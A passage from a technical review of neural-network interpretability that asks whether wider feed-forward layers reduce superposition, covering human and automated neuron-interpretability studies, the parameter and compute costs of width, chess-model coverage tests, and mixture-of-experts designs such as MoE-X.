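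Participants in the forced-choice task can also score above chance by working out what a unit does not respond to and ruling out an image. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because participants could still rule out images this way. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, with 83% compared with 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32's score was further above its new baseline, by about 27 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

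Small differences between models in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable, including the apparent disadvantage of newer designs. Because only two of the nine models have a measured baseline, the correction weakens the evidence against a benefit from size, but it doesn't show that size helps.

Colin and colleagues then compared six vision transformers by asking participants to study a feature and click where they expected it to appear in a new image. There was no second image to rule out, and chance was 50 on a 100-point scale. Five of the models were the same size, but their scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, to 86 for a model trained on labelled ones. So the training method can make a large difference at the same width. A model half as wide, also trained on labelled images, scored 80, and people's written descriptions of its features fitted the images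 as well as those for the wider label-trained model. The features in this study were directions found by sparse autoencoders, so the scores don't show how clear the models' own neurons were.

### Wider layers in 835 models

Testing every unit of many models with human participants is too expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. The program compares the two new images with the strongly and weakly activating examples and calculates the probability of the right choice. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the human data.

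They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between models came from their least interpretable units, since the most interpretable ones scored about the same across models.

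Within models, however, wider layers scored higher. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by width relative to the rest of the model, the correlation between width and average score was 0.94. For batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, it was only 0.41. A correlation across five averages is weak evidence about individual layers, but the superposition account predicts this pattern. The researchers took it as a hint that widening layers, instead of adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable.

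The wide layers may be clearer partly or entirely because they come later in the network. Convolutional networks usually have more channels in their later layers, and later layers also scored higher, apart from an early dip and a drop at the very end. The study also compared each layer with others in the same model, so it doesn't show what would happen if a designer doubled the width of every layer. The program, like the human participants, can use the weakly activating examples to rule out an image, so its scores may have the same uneven baselines that Colin and colleagues found.

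### Neurons in larger language models

Two 2023 studies of language model size seem to disagree. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in GPT-2, used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and scored how well the predictions matched the real ones. The method worked poorly for larger models. They suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

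In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues instead chose a feature, such as whether a text is in French, and trained simple classifiers to detect it from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model may have a neuron for that feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented the features with fewer neurons. But as the models grew, only some features gained a dedicated neuron, while others split into more specific features or changed little.

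Both results can be true of the same models. Bills and colleagues scored whole neurons, so their average score falls if many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best neurons for each feature, and a larger model has more candidates. A larger model could therefore have more neurons that detect French well and also a larger proportion that nobody can describe. A good French detector may also respond to other things that are missing from the test data.

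These results date from early 2023 and come from models far smaller than today's best. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) questions part of what such studies measure. It examines individual feed-forward neurons and argues that words with several meanings distort measures of superposition. If a neuron responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money, a measure based on concepts counts two unrelated features, although the neuron may only be detecting the word. Adding neurons wouldn't necessarily change that neuron's score, because it may already represent a single feature.

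### Why model size is a poor test of width

A larger model differs from a smaller one in more than width. In an ordinary transformer, the number of parameters grows roughly as

P ∝ d · w²

where d is the number of blocks and w is the length of the residual stream vector. The feed-forward layers usually widen in proportion to w. With a fixed number of parameters, doubling the width would leave room for only a quarter as many blocks, so designers who want the best performance don't put all of a larger budget into width.

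Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. The best-performing model had 6 blocks at the smallest budget and 40 at the largest. In their fitted trend, the best depth grows as P^0.46, where P is the number of parameters. This implies that width grows as P^0.27.

Under that trend, a model with ten times the parameters has about 2.9 times as many blocks, but each layer is only about 1.9 times as wide. The exact exponents, and the finding that depth should grow faster than width, may not hold for large models, because the experiments stopped at 50 million parameters, used one training recipe, and let the proportions of the feed-forward layers vary. But any comparison between models of different sizes still has to account for how much of the difference in size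 comes from width.

Extra depth can change what the average neuron does, since both the automated image study and Bills and colleagues found that interpretability varied with a layer's position. Larger models are also often trained on more data, as Sun and colleagues' were, which gives them more chances to learn rare features. If the number of features doubles while the layer becomes 1.9 times as wide, there are slightly more features per neuron than before.

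The number of features a model represents can change with its width, even when the data stay the same. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) describe two ways a model could use extra dimensions. They studied a toy network with 10,240 features, similar to that of Elhage and colleagues. Under weak superposition, features overlap little and the network leaves out those it has no room for, so added dimensions can go to features it previously ignored. Under strong superposition, the network represents far more features than it has dimensions, and added dimensions reduce the interference between features.

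In the second case, the loss was lower at the same width and fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of dimensions, m, grew. Random directions give the same rate because their typical overlap of 1/√m produces a squared error of about 1/m, or about 0.016 in 64 dimensions and 0.008 in 128. Doubling the width halves the squared error from each overlap, but the features still overlap.

Liu and colleagues argue that strong superposition is the more relevant case for language models, because they must represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. A model with 4,000 dimensions would need more than twelve times as many to give each token its own perpendicular direction. Doubling the width of such a model improves it but still leaves it far short of one dimension per feature. Sun and colleagues point out that the 1/m rule also requires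 features to occur about equally often.

The dimensions in this argument are those of the vector that carries the representations, which corresponds to the residual stream in a transformer. The argument therefore doesn't directly predict how many feed-forward neurons will respond to a single feature. It does explain how a model can keep improving with width even if its features never separate, so the lack of clearer units in larger models is less surprising. Those comparisons are good evidence that ordinary scaling won't make neurons interpretable, but weak evidence about a layer widened far beyond its usual proportions while depth and data stay the same.

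### Whether clear neurons help or hurt performance

If larger models perform better and have less interpretable neurons, mixing might contribute to their performance. Wang and colleagues proposed this in *Learning from Emergence* (2024), arguing that monosemantic neurons hold large models back. They developed a way to detect and discourage such neurons during training, and reported improvements on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

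Yan and colleagues disputed this conclusion later that year in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They found that it didn't hold when they changed the model. They also tried the opposite intervention while training language models on human preferences, by adding a loss term that reduces correlations between features. Activations became sparser, and the models learned the preferences better.

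The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the interventions used different measures at different stages of training. Low correlation is also an imperfect measure of monosemanticity. For example, if two independent, equally variable features are rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons, each neuron mixes both features, yet the neurons' activations are uncorrelated. An improvement from reducing correlations therefore needn't come from clearer neurons.

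Comparisons between finished models are inconclusive. In the automated study, more accurate image models had less interpretable units. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three tasks, but with only six models, they could have missed a fairly strong one. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, whether clean solutions had a lower loss than mixed ones depended on the task.

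Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tracked a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data, so width and architecture stayed fixed. The average interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The units that lost the most clarity between the second and last passes fitted this explanation. If it is right, some of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability doesn't come from features sharing neurons, and a wider layer wouldn't remove that part.

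## What a wider layer costs in parameters, arithmetic and memory

Testing whether much wider feed-forward layers have neurons that are easier to interpret would require training a model with such layers. The number of weights in the model determines most of the compute and memory needed.

### The cost of one neuron

Let d be the length of the residual stream vector and m the number of neurons in a feed-forward layer. The layer's first matrix has a weight from each of the d inputs to each neuron, and its second has a weight from each neuron to each of the d outputs. Ignoring biases, the number of weights is

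2dm

For each token, every weight takes one multiplication and one addition, together called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). A forward pass through the layer therefore takes 2dm MACs per token, or 4dm floating-point operations (FLOPs).

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as the forward pass alone. The backward pass computes how small changes to the weights would affect the loss. For each matrix, this takes two more multiplications of the same size, one for the effect of the matrix's own weights and one for the effect of its inputs, which is used to compute the effects of weights in earlier layers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives from this the rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOPs per weight per token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also counts the backward pass as twice the arithmetic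 of the forward pass.

The feed-forward layer's weights and arithmetic grow in proportion to m, the number of neurons, but they quadruple if the designer also doubles d, the length of the residual stream, when doubling m. Attention grows with d too, because its four matrices have about 4d² weights in total. With the common choice of m = 4d, a block has 8d² feed-forward weights and about 4d² attention weights, or about 12d² in all.

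Many recent models use gated layers such as ReGLU, which compute a second weighted sum for each neuron. This requires a second input matrix and raises the number of weights to 3dm. For the same number of weights, a gated layer has two-thirds as many neurons as an ungated one, for example 2,048 instead of 3,072. So when Abedsoltan and colleagues switched from ReLU to ReGLU at equal width, they also added a matrix of weights.

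### GPT-2 with four and sixteen times the neurons

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Each feed-forward layer has 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 4.7 million, and the attention in each block has about 2.4 million. The 12 blocks together have about 85 million weights.

Two-thirds of those weights are in the feed-forward layers, so multiplying the number of neurons by k multiplies the blocks' weights by (1 + 2k)/3. Quadrupling the neurons triples the weights, and using 16 times as many neurons multiplies the weights by 11.

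Some of the model's arithmetic doesn't depend on m. Attention compares each token with earlier ones, which takes up to 19 million MACs per token when the text fills GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens. The output layer, which scores about 50,000 possible next tokens, takes another 39 million. The table includes both, so its arithmetic grows more slowly than the blocks' weights as m increases.

| Neurons per layer | Weights in the blocks | Forward MACs per token, whole model | Memory for neuron activations in training |
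|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 85 million | 142 million | 39 GB |
| 12,288 | 255 million (3.0×) | 312 million (2.2×) | 155 GB |
| 49,152 | 934 million (11×) | 992 million (7.0×) | 618 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 billion (217×) | 18.5 billion (130×) | 12.6 TB |

The last column shows the memory needed to store activations from the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. It assumes one 16-bit number per neuron for each of 524,288 tokens, the batch size for most of the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how loss depends on model size, data and compute. A computer can store less by processing the batch in pieces, or by discarding activations and recalculating them, which adds arithmetic. Large models need such measures even at ordinary widths. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that storing every intermediate value would take 84 TB for a model with 64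 blocks, a residual stream of width 8,192 and batches of 4 million tokens.

Training also needs memory for the weights themselves. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for each weight. With 32-bit numbers, the weight, its gradient and the two averages together take 16 bytes. That comes to 1.4 GB for GPT-2's blocks, or 15 GB if the blocks have sixteen times as many neurons.

A trained model can discard each layer's activations as soon as it has used them. It must keep, for every earlier token, the vectors that attention looks up, but their total size depends on the attention layers and the number of blocks, not on m.

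Quadrupling the residual stream as well to reach 12,288 neurons per layer would give the blocks 1.36 billion weights, 16 times as many as in the original model. Widening only the feed-forward layers gives them 255 million, but it leaves the inputs to those layers just as crowded, and crowded inputs limited the number of monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy network.

### A neuron for each of a million features

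If a model with GPT-2's residual stream had a separate neuron for each of a million features in one layer, that layer would need 2 × 768 × 1,000,000 weights, or about 1.5 billion. This is 18 times as many as in all of GPT-2's blocks together. The last row of the table shows the total for doing this in all 12 layers.

Different layers may represent different features. If the million features were spread evenly over the 12 layers, each layer would need only about 83,000 neurons, and the feed-forward layers would have 1.5 billion weights in total. A feature that several layers use would need a neuron in each of them, so the true total probably lies between 1.5 billion and the total for a million neurons in every layer.

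A million neurons may also be far too few. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) mentions that researchers extracted about twelve million interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude larger. With one neuron per feature and a residual stream of 8,192, twelve million features would require about 200 billion weights in a single layer. A hundred times as many features would require about 20 trillion.

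These figures also assume that training gives each feature exactly one neuron, without the chance collisions that Lecomte and colleagues described.

### How few neurons could do the same work

Adler and Shavit studied how few neurons a network needs if features may share them. In their main problem, each feature is true or false, and each of n output features is true exactly when two particular input features are both true. Very few input features are true at once.

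The lower bound comes from counting. A fixed architecture must be able to solve any problem of this kind, and only its weights determine which one it solves, so the weights must contain enough information to tell the problems apart. The simplest case is a network that reorders n features. There are n! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(n!) bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million features. The number of bits grows in proportion to n log n. The bound for pairs of features grows at the same rate, even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of the inputs.

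A square matrix that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, m² has to be at least of the order of n log n, so the number of neurons is at least of the order of

√(n log n)

For a million features, this is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million weights, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. Giving each feature its own neuron takes more than 200 times as many neurons.

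Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the bound, with on the order of √n log n neurons, or about 20,000 for a million features. It assigns each output feature a random set of neurons. Each of the feature's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and every neuron has a bias of −1. The sum is 1 if both inputs are present and zero or less otherwise, so the ReLU outputs a signal only when both are present. The sets overlap, which causes some stray activations, but the next matrix averages over each feature's whole set, which makes the errors small enough for a threshold to remove. The network computes every answer correctly, but nobody could label its neurons, because each one belongs to the sets of roughly a thousand features.

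Representing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, because there are so many nearly perpendicular directions. A layer with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. This limit depends on the number of weights, so a network can't keep adding features to the same neurons.

We can't calculate from these bounds how many neurons a real language model needs, because the constants could change the figures considerably and real features often vary in strength. The bound on neurons also assumes square matrices, whereas feed-forward layers are rectangular. At d = 768, 20 million weights would be enough for about 13,000 neurons. The design must also be larger when more features are active at once, by a factor of the order of v2ᵛ log n for v active inputs. For eight active features, as in Jermyn and colleagues' network, v2ᵛ alone is 2,048.

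Training also doesn't necessarily find such efficient solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a small network trained on a related problem didn't approach these limits, partly because the experimenters restricted only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of weights. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work found their scheme of overlapping sets in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

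The bound on information also applies to networks without superposition. It requires only about 20 bits per feature, while an ordinary layer with d = 768 uses 1,536 weights per neuron. If each input feature also had its own neuron, a neuron that detects a pair of features would need only two incoming connections. Having one neuron per feature therefore needs so many weights largely because each neuron is connected to every input and output.

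### What else the compute could buy

GPT-2 with four times the neurons has three times the weights in its blocks. Not all of that increase should be attributed to interpretability, because a model with more weights usually predicts text better. The wide model should be compared both with the original GPT-2 and with a model trained on the same compute in the shape that gives the lowest loss. The developer gives up that better model by choosing the wide one, so a comparison with the original alone is not enough to conclude that widening improved both performance and interpretability.

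A fair comparison for the wide GPT-2 would be a model that also has about 255 million weights in its blocks. In GPT-2's proportions, this means about 17 blocks, a residual stream of about 1,100 and 4,400 neurons per layer. The wide model has nearly three times as many neurons per layer and about twice as many in total. If, as a made-up example, it only matched the loss of an ordinary model with 200 million weights, then 115 million of the 170 million weights added to GPT-2 would have gone towards better predictions. The other 55 million would be the extra weights needed because of the unusual shape. A developer would also need to check whether training a smaller model on more text would have been better still.

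Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would have "a large performance cost" for a fixed number of neurons. But they argued that compute is the real constraint, and imagined a network that uses compute only for active neurons. If a neuron responds to five features, each present on 1% of inputs and never together, it is active 5% of the time. Five separate neurons would each be active 1% of the time, so they would use the same total compute and avoid interference. In such a network, superposition would probably no longer be the best solution. They considered this too optimistic for real hardware, but it shows that the performance lost by removing superposition depends on how a network uses its compute. They also noted that a model without superposition could be useful for research even if it performed poorly, because researchers could check their methods against its known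 features.

### How much performance depends on shape

Using more of a fixed number of weights for width sacrifices little performance if many shapes perform almost equally well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes with the same number of weights outside the embeddings. A model with 6 blocks and a residual stream of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 blocks and a stream of 1,600.

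Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a reason for this. They split the loss that a better model could avoid into parts due to limited training, width and depth. The width part falls as 1/d, as in the toy network of Liu and colleagues, and the depth part falls as 1/L, where L is the number of blocks. For a fixed number of weights, the sum of the width and depth parts is lowest at a constant ratio of d to L. Their fit to the Chinchilla models, a set of language models trained to study scaling, puts this ratio at about 64, which is also GPT-2's ratio (768/12). The avoidable loss stays within 5% of its minimum for ratios between about 20 and 180.

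In the same theory, the avoidable loss falls only as the sixth root of compute when the developer divides compute optimally between model size and training data. Making up for a 5% rise in that loss therefore takes about 34% more compute, since 1.05⁶ is about 1.34.

Studies agree less on how the best shape changes as models grow. In Liu and Gore's account, width and depth grow together, while Sun and colleagues found that depth should grow faster in their small models. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, concluded from 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters that width should grow faster. In their fit, the best width grows as compute to the power 0.34 and the best depth as compute to the power 0.12. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) also found that width should grow faster, but for models that analyse particle-physics data.

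If Fahim and Karim are right, developers who care only about performance will widen their layers somewhat anyway, but not nearly enough to give each feature its own neuron. If feed-forward layers widen in proportion to the residual stream, ten times the compute makes each layer about 2.2 times as wide. Even if the trend held that far, widening a layer from 3,072 neurons to a million would take about 25 million times the compute.

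These ratios mostly concern the residual stream. Experiments on feed-forward layers suggest that widening them further would do little to improve performance. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, trained more than 200 models and varied how they divided a fixed number of weights between feed-forward layers and attention. Too many weights in either raised the loss. At 1 billion parameters, their best design had 4,096 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 2,560. It reached a loss of 2.782 and an average accuracy of 57.0% on nine benchmarks. A model with the shape of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 8,192 neurons per layer and a stream of 2,048, reached 2.803 and 54.9%. The better model had half as many neurons per layer, but its residual stream was also wider.

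Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, went further and made the feed-forward layers narrower than the residual stream. In a gated model with GPT-2's dimensions, they replaced each layer of 3,072 neurons with eight consecutive layers of 384. The number of weights and neurons stayed the same, and the loss fell slightly, from 3.766 to 3.742. Larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, combined narrow layers with a longer stream and fewer blocks, and performed about as well as ordinary ones. In mixture-of-experts models, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) found that the ratio of feed-forward width to stream length had little effect on loss.

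None of these experiments tested layers hundreds of times wider than usual, but they suggest that developers would widen layers that far for interpretability, not performance. Such a model may run faster than its amount of arithmetic suggests, because a computer can process all the neurons in a layer at once but has to run the blocks in order. *How to scale your HEP ML models* found that deeper networks took longer than wider ones for the same number of FLOPs. Bian and colleagues found that models with the same number of weights generated text faster when more of the weights were in feed-forward layers and fewer in attention.

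### Three ways to pay less

The formula 2dm assumes that every neuron connects to the whole residual stream, that every neuron runs for every token, and that the neurons are part of the model. Dropping any of these assumptions makes extra width cheaper:

- **Fewer connections.** If each neuron has c incoming and c outgoing connections, the layer needs 2cm weights instead of 2dm. A million neurons could share the 4.7 million weights of one GPT-2 layer if each had fewer than five connections in total, instead of 1,536. Current graphics processors gain little from weights scattered in this way.
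- **Fewer active neurons.** If a mixture of experts ran 3,072 neurons out of a million for each token, it would take as much feed-forward arithmetic as GPT-2 does now, apart from the work of choosing them, but the computer would still have to store all the weights.
- **Width only for analysis.** A sparse autoencoder with a million units and d = 768 also has about 1.5 billion weights, and someone has to train it. But the original model can run without it, so people who only use the model don't pay for the extra width.

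## Chess and language models with wide, sparsely active layers

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested the effect of width directly, since comparisons between finished models can't isolate it. They trained small transformers with feed-forward layers of different widths and kept the rest of the model fixed. The widest layers had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number for a model of that shape. They also varied how many neurons were active at once, and expected wider layers and fewer active neurons to reduce superposition. Because very wide layers take a lot of compute, they then used a mixture of experts, which adds neurons without running all of them for every token.

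### Why chess

A chess position has an obvious set of features, namely which piece stands on which square. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) showed that a small transformer keeps track of these features. The model had 8 blocks, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. It was trained to predict the next character in 16 million human games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It was given neither the board state nor the rules, yet 99.6% of its moves were legal.

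Karvonen trained linear classifiers to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, and they were right 99.1% of the time. When the model had random weights, the figure was 75.0%. Accuracy can be that high even with an untrained model because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and many pieces stay where they started.

The model also uses this information. Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the residual stream. Afterwards, 90.4% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 41.0% with unmodified activations. The positions of the pieces are therefore features in the full sense, because the network both represents and uses them.

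### Coverage and reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned the chessboard into a test for sparse autoencoders, and Yang and colleagues applied the same test to neurons. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". A neuron predicts a property whenever its activation exceeds some fraction t of its maximum. The quality of the predictions is their F1 score:

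F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the proportion of the neuron's active positions in which the property is true, and recall is the proportion of positions with the property in which the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 positions, 80 of which have a white knight on f3, and the data contain 200 positions with a knight there. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4, and F1 is about 0.53.

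Coverage takes the best F1 score that any neuron reaches for each property, at any threshold, and averages these over all the properties:

coverage = (1/768) Σ_g max_{i,t} F1(neuron i, threshold t, property g)

The score equals 1 if every property has a neuron that detects it perfectly. A neuron that is always active scores slightly above zero. A board holds at most 32 pieces, so the average property is true in at most 32 out of 768 cases, or about 4%, which gives an always-active neuron an average F1 of at most 0.08.

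Reconstruction tests the neurons together. The experimenters use 1,000 games to find the properties that each neuron predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they place a piece on a square whenever any neuron that is precise for that property is active, then calculate F1 for the resulting board. A neuron that is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 misses most knights on f3, so it does little for coverage. It can still help reconstruction if other neurons detect the knight in other positions.

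Karvonen and colleagues' best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 on a chess model with random weights. Linear classifiers using the trained model's activations scored 0.98 on both measures. The activations therefore contain nearly everything about the position, but few of the autoencoders' units match a single property cleanly. The 768 properties leave out other things the model may represent, and Karvonen and colleagues also found units for pinned pieces and for rooks that threaten a queen.

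### Widening the feed-forward layer

Yang and colleagues trained transformers with 8 blocks on chess games and scored the neurons in the sixth feed-forward layer, where reconstruction was highest. In one series of models, they kept the residual stream at 512 dimensions and set the number of neurons per layer to 2, 4, 8 or 16 times that, or 1,024 to 8,192. In another, they kept the multiplier at 4 and widened the whole model, with 256 to 2,048 neurons per layer.

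Coverage rose in both series, but for a given number of parameters it rose more when only the feed-forward layers got wider. The network with a multiplier of 16 scored 0.53.

Raising the multiplier from 4 to 16 triples the weights in each block, from 12d² to 36d², as it would in GPT-2. At d = 512, the whole model grows from 25 million weights to 75 million.

Widening only the feed-forward layers gives more neurons for the same number of weights. To reach 75 million weights with a multiplier of 4, the residual stream would need about 887 dimensions, and each layer would have about 3,500 neurons instead of 8,192. The series also overlap very little. The largest model in the second series has 2,048 neurons per layer and a multiplier of 4, the same shape as one in the first, so the second series has nothing as large as the two widest networks in the first.

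For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 units on the residual stream of the model with a multiplier of 4. It scored 0.45, and they describe the total parameter count as similar to the widest network's. This is roughly true if every block gets its own autoencoder. Each autoencoder has 2 × 512 × 4,096 weights, or 4.2 million, so eight of them and the model come to 59 million. A researcher studying only one layer needs one autoencoder, for a total of 29 million, well under half the size of the wide model. The wide layer also had twice as many units as the autoencoder, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 8,192 units score higher than those with 4,096. The wide layer's higher score, 0.53 compared with 0.45, is therefore weak evidence that it would beat an autoencoder with equally many units.

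### Clearer neurons, or more of them

Coverage depends only on the best neuron for each property, so it can rise even if the average neuron becomes no clearer. If 5% of the neurons in any layer were perfect detectors, each for a randomly chosen property, a layer of 2,048 neurons would have about 102 detectors, covering about 96 of the 768 properties. A layer of 8,192 would have about 410, covering about 317. The number of properties with a detector would more than triple, but the other 95% of neurons would be as hard to describe as before.

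Luck can also produce matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper warns that when many explanations fit equally well, the chance of finding a false one grows with the number of candidates. In this case, luck probably matters less than the number of detectors. If the F1 scores of unrelated neurons followed a normal distribution, the best of 2,048 would typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 8,192 about 3.8. The random-weight model's coverage of 0.11 also suggests that lucky matches are weak, although that score came from an autoencoder's units, and a wide layer's neurons might score differently.

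Yang and colleagues report no control for the number of neurons. A simple control would be to draw 2,048 neurons at random from the layer of 8,192, calculate their coverage, and repeat many times. If the average still exceeded the score of a network trained with 2,048 neurons, the wider network's typical neurons would be better detectors. In the imagined example, the average would equal the narrower network's score.

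*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on the same architecture with random weights. For the chess study, this would mean testing one random network at each width to measure how much of the rise comes from luck. Choosing the best neuron and threshold on some games and scoring them on others would serve a similar purpose. The reconstruction score is harder to raise by adding useless neurons, because it is already measured on separate games and false alarms there lower it.

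Without such controls, the width study supports only the conclusion that a wider layer contains good detectors for more of the board. That is useful to someone who wants a list of the model's features, but a neuron picked at random may or may not be easier to describe. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width while their proportion fell.

### Activation sparsity

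Yang and colleagues next varied how many neurons were active at once by replacing GELU with ReLU or by using TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. They also tried an L1 penalty but found it hard to tune and ineffective at turning neurons off.

Sparser activations usually gave higher coverage, and the gain was larger in larger models. But the sparsest networks were not always the best, and Yang and colleagues found the right level of sparsity hard to identify.

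One possible reason is that a chess position can have up to 32 pieces, so if every active neuron represented one piece on one square, the model would need up to 32 active neurons for the pieces, and more for anything else it represents. With a lower limit on active neurons, some neurons have to represent several pieces, or the model has to use combinations of neurons. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post about language models made of many tiny experts, gives an example in which one unit alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each unit then contributes to two unrelated meanings. In Bricken and colleagues' example with four possible next words, training similarly favors a neuron that responds to two features when only one neuron is available.

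### A mixture of experts as one wide layer

A mixture of experts replaces a feed-forward layer with M smaller ones, called experts, and a router. The router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the expert's learned vector and the token's vector. It converts the k highest scores into weights that add up to 1 and gives every other expert a weight of 0, so only the k chosen experts run.

Let zⱼ be the activations of the neurons in expert j, Vⱼ its output matrix and ωⱼ its weight from the router. The layer's output is

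y = Σⱼ ωⱼ (Vⱼ zⱼ)

Since ωⱼ is a single number, it can multiply the activations instead of the expert's output:

y = Σⱼ Vⱼ (ωⱼ zⱼ)

Now place the output matrices side by side to make one wide matrix, V = [V₁ V₂ … V_M], and join the scaled activations into one long list, z = (ω₁z₁, ω₂z₂, …, ω_M z_M). The sum becomes

y = Vz

An ordinary feed-forward layer computes its output in the same way. If each of M experts has D neurons, the mixture is equivalent to a layer of M × D neurons in which every neuron outside the chosen experts is exactly zero. For example, suppose two experts have two neurons each, with activations (4, 0) and (1, 3). If the router gives the experts weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the equivalent layer's activations are (3, 0, 0.25, 0.75). If it chooses only the first expert, with a weight of 1, they are (4, 0, 0, 0).

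Liu, Dettmers and colleagues had derived the same identity in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (2023) while looking for efficient designs, and Yang and colleagues applied it to interpretability. The chess models Yang and colleagues trained had eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and ran two experts per token. Each layer therefore had 16,384 neurons, at least 12,288 of which were off for each token, and needed about as much arithmetic as a layer with 4,096.

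The experts can be as small as one neuron. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) describes PEER, a layer with more than a million single-neuron experts. Comparing each token with a million router vectors would be too slow, so PEER builds each expert's vector from two halves, drawn from two sets of 1,024. It finds the best halves in each set and then searches only their combinations. PEER assembles the chosen neurons into a small feed-forward layer for each token.

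Despite the equivalence, a mixture can be harder to interpret than an ordinary wide layer. In an ordinary layer, a neuron's own weights determine whether it is active, but in a mixture the router can turn it off even when its feature is present. If a feature occurs in tokens that go to several experts, each of those experts needs its own neuron for it. The 16,384 neurons may therefore represent far fewer than 16,384 features, and each may miss many occurrences of its feature, which lowers its recall.

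### Routing to the sparsest experts

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, many neurons inside the chosen experts can be active, and the router is trained only to improve predictions. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to make the activations sparser. Its experts use ReLU, and its router chooses the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons for the current token.

Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. For each input i, it calculates the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of the weights from that input to all the neurons in an expert. If these weights follow a normal distribution, the neurons' weighted sums for an input x do too, with mean m = Σ μᵢxᵢ and variance s² = Σ σᵢ²xᵢ². A ReLU neuron is active when its sum is positive, so the expected number of active neurons is

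D × Φ(m/s)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. With 2,048 neurons and m/s = −1, about 325 should be active. At −2, the number is about 47, so the router would prefer that expert.

The means and variances don't depend on the token, so they can be calculated once per batch. The estimates were accurate enough to rank experts, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between the router's scores and the actual number of active neurons. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through these estimates, which makes the chosen experts even sparser.

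Liu and colleagues had used nearly the opposite rule, with a router that chose the experts whose neurons had the highest average weighted sum. Their model predicted text better than Switch, a standard mixture of experts. Either rule can work because the experts and the router learn together.

### Results with equal active parameters

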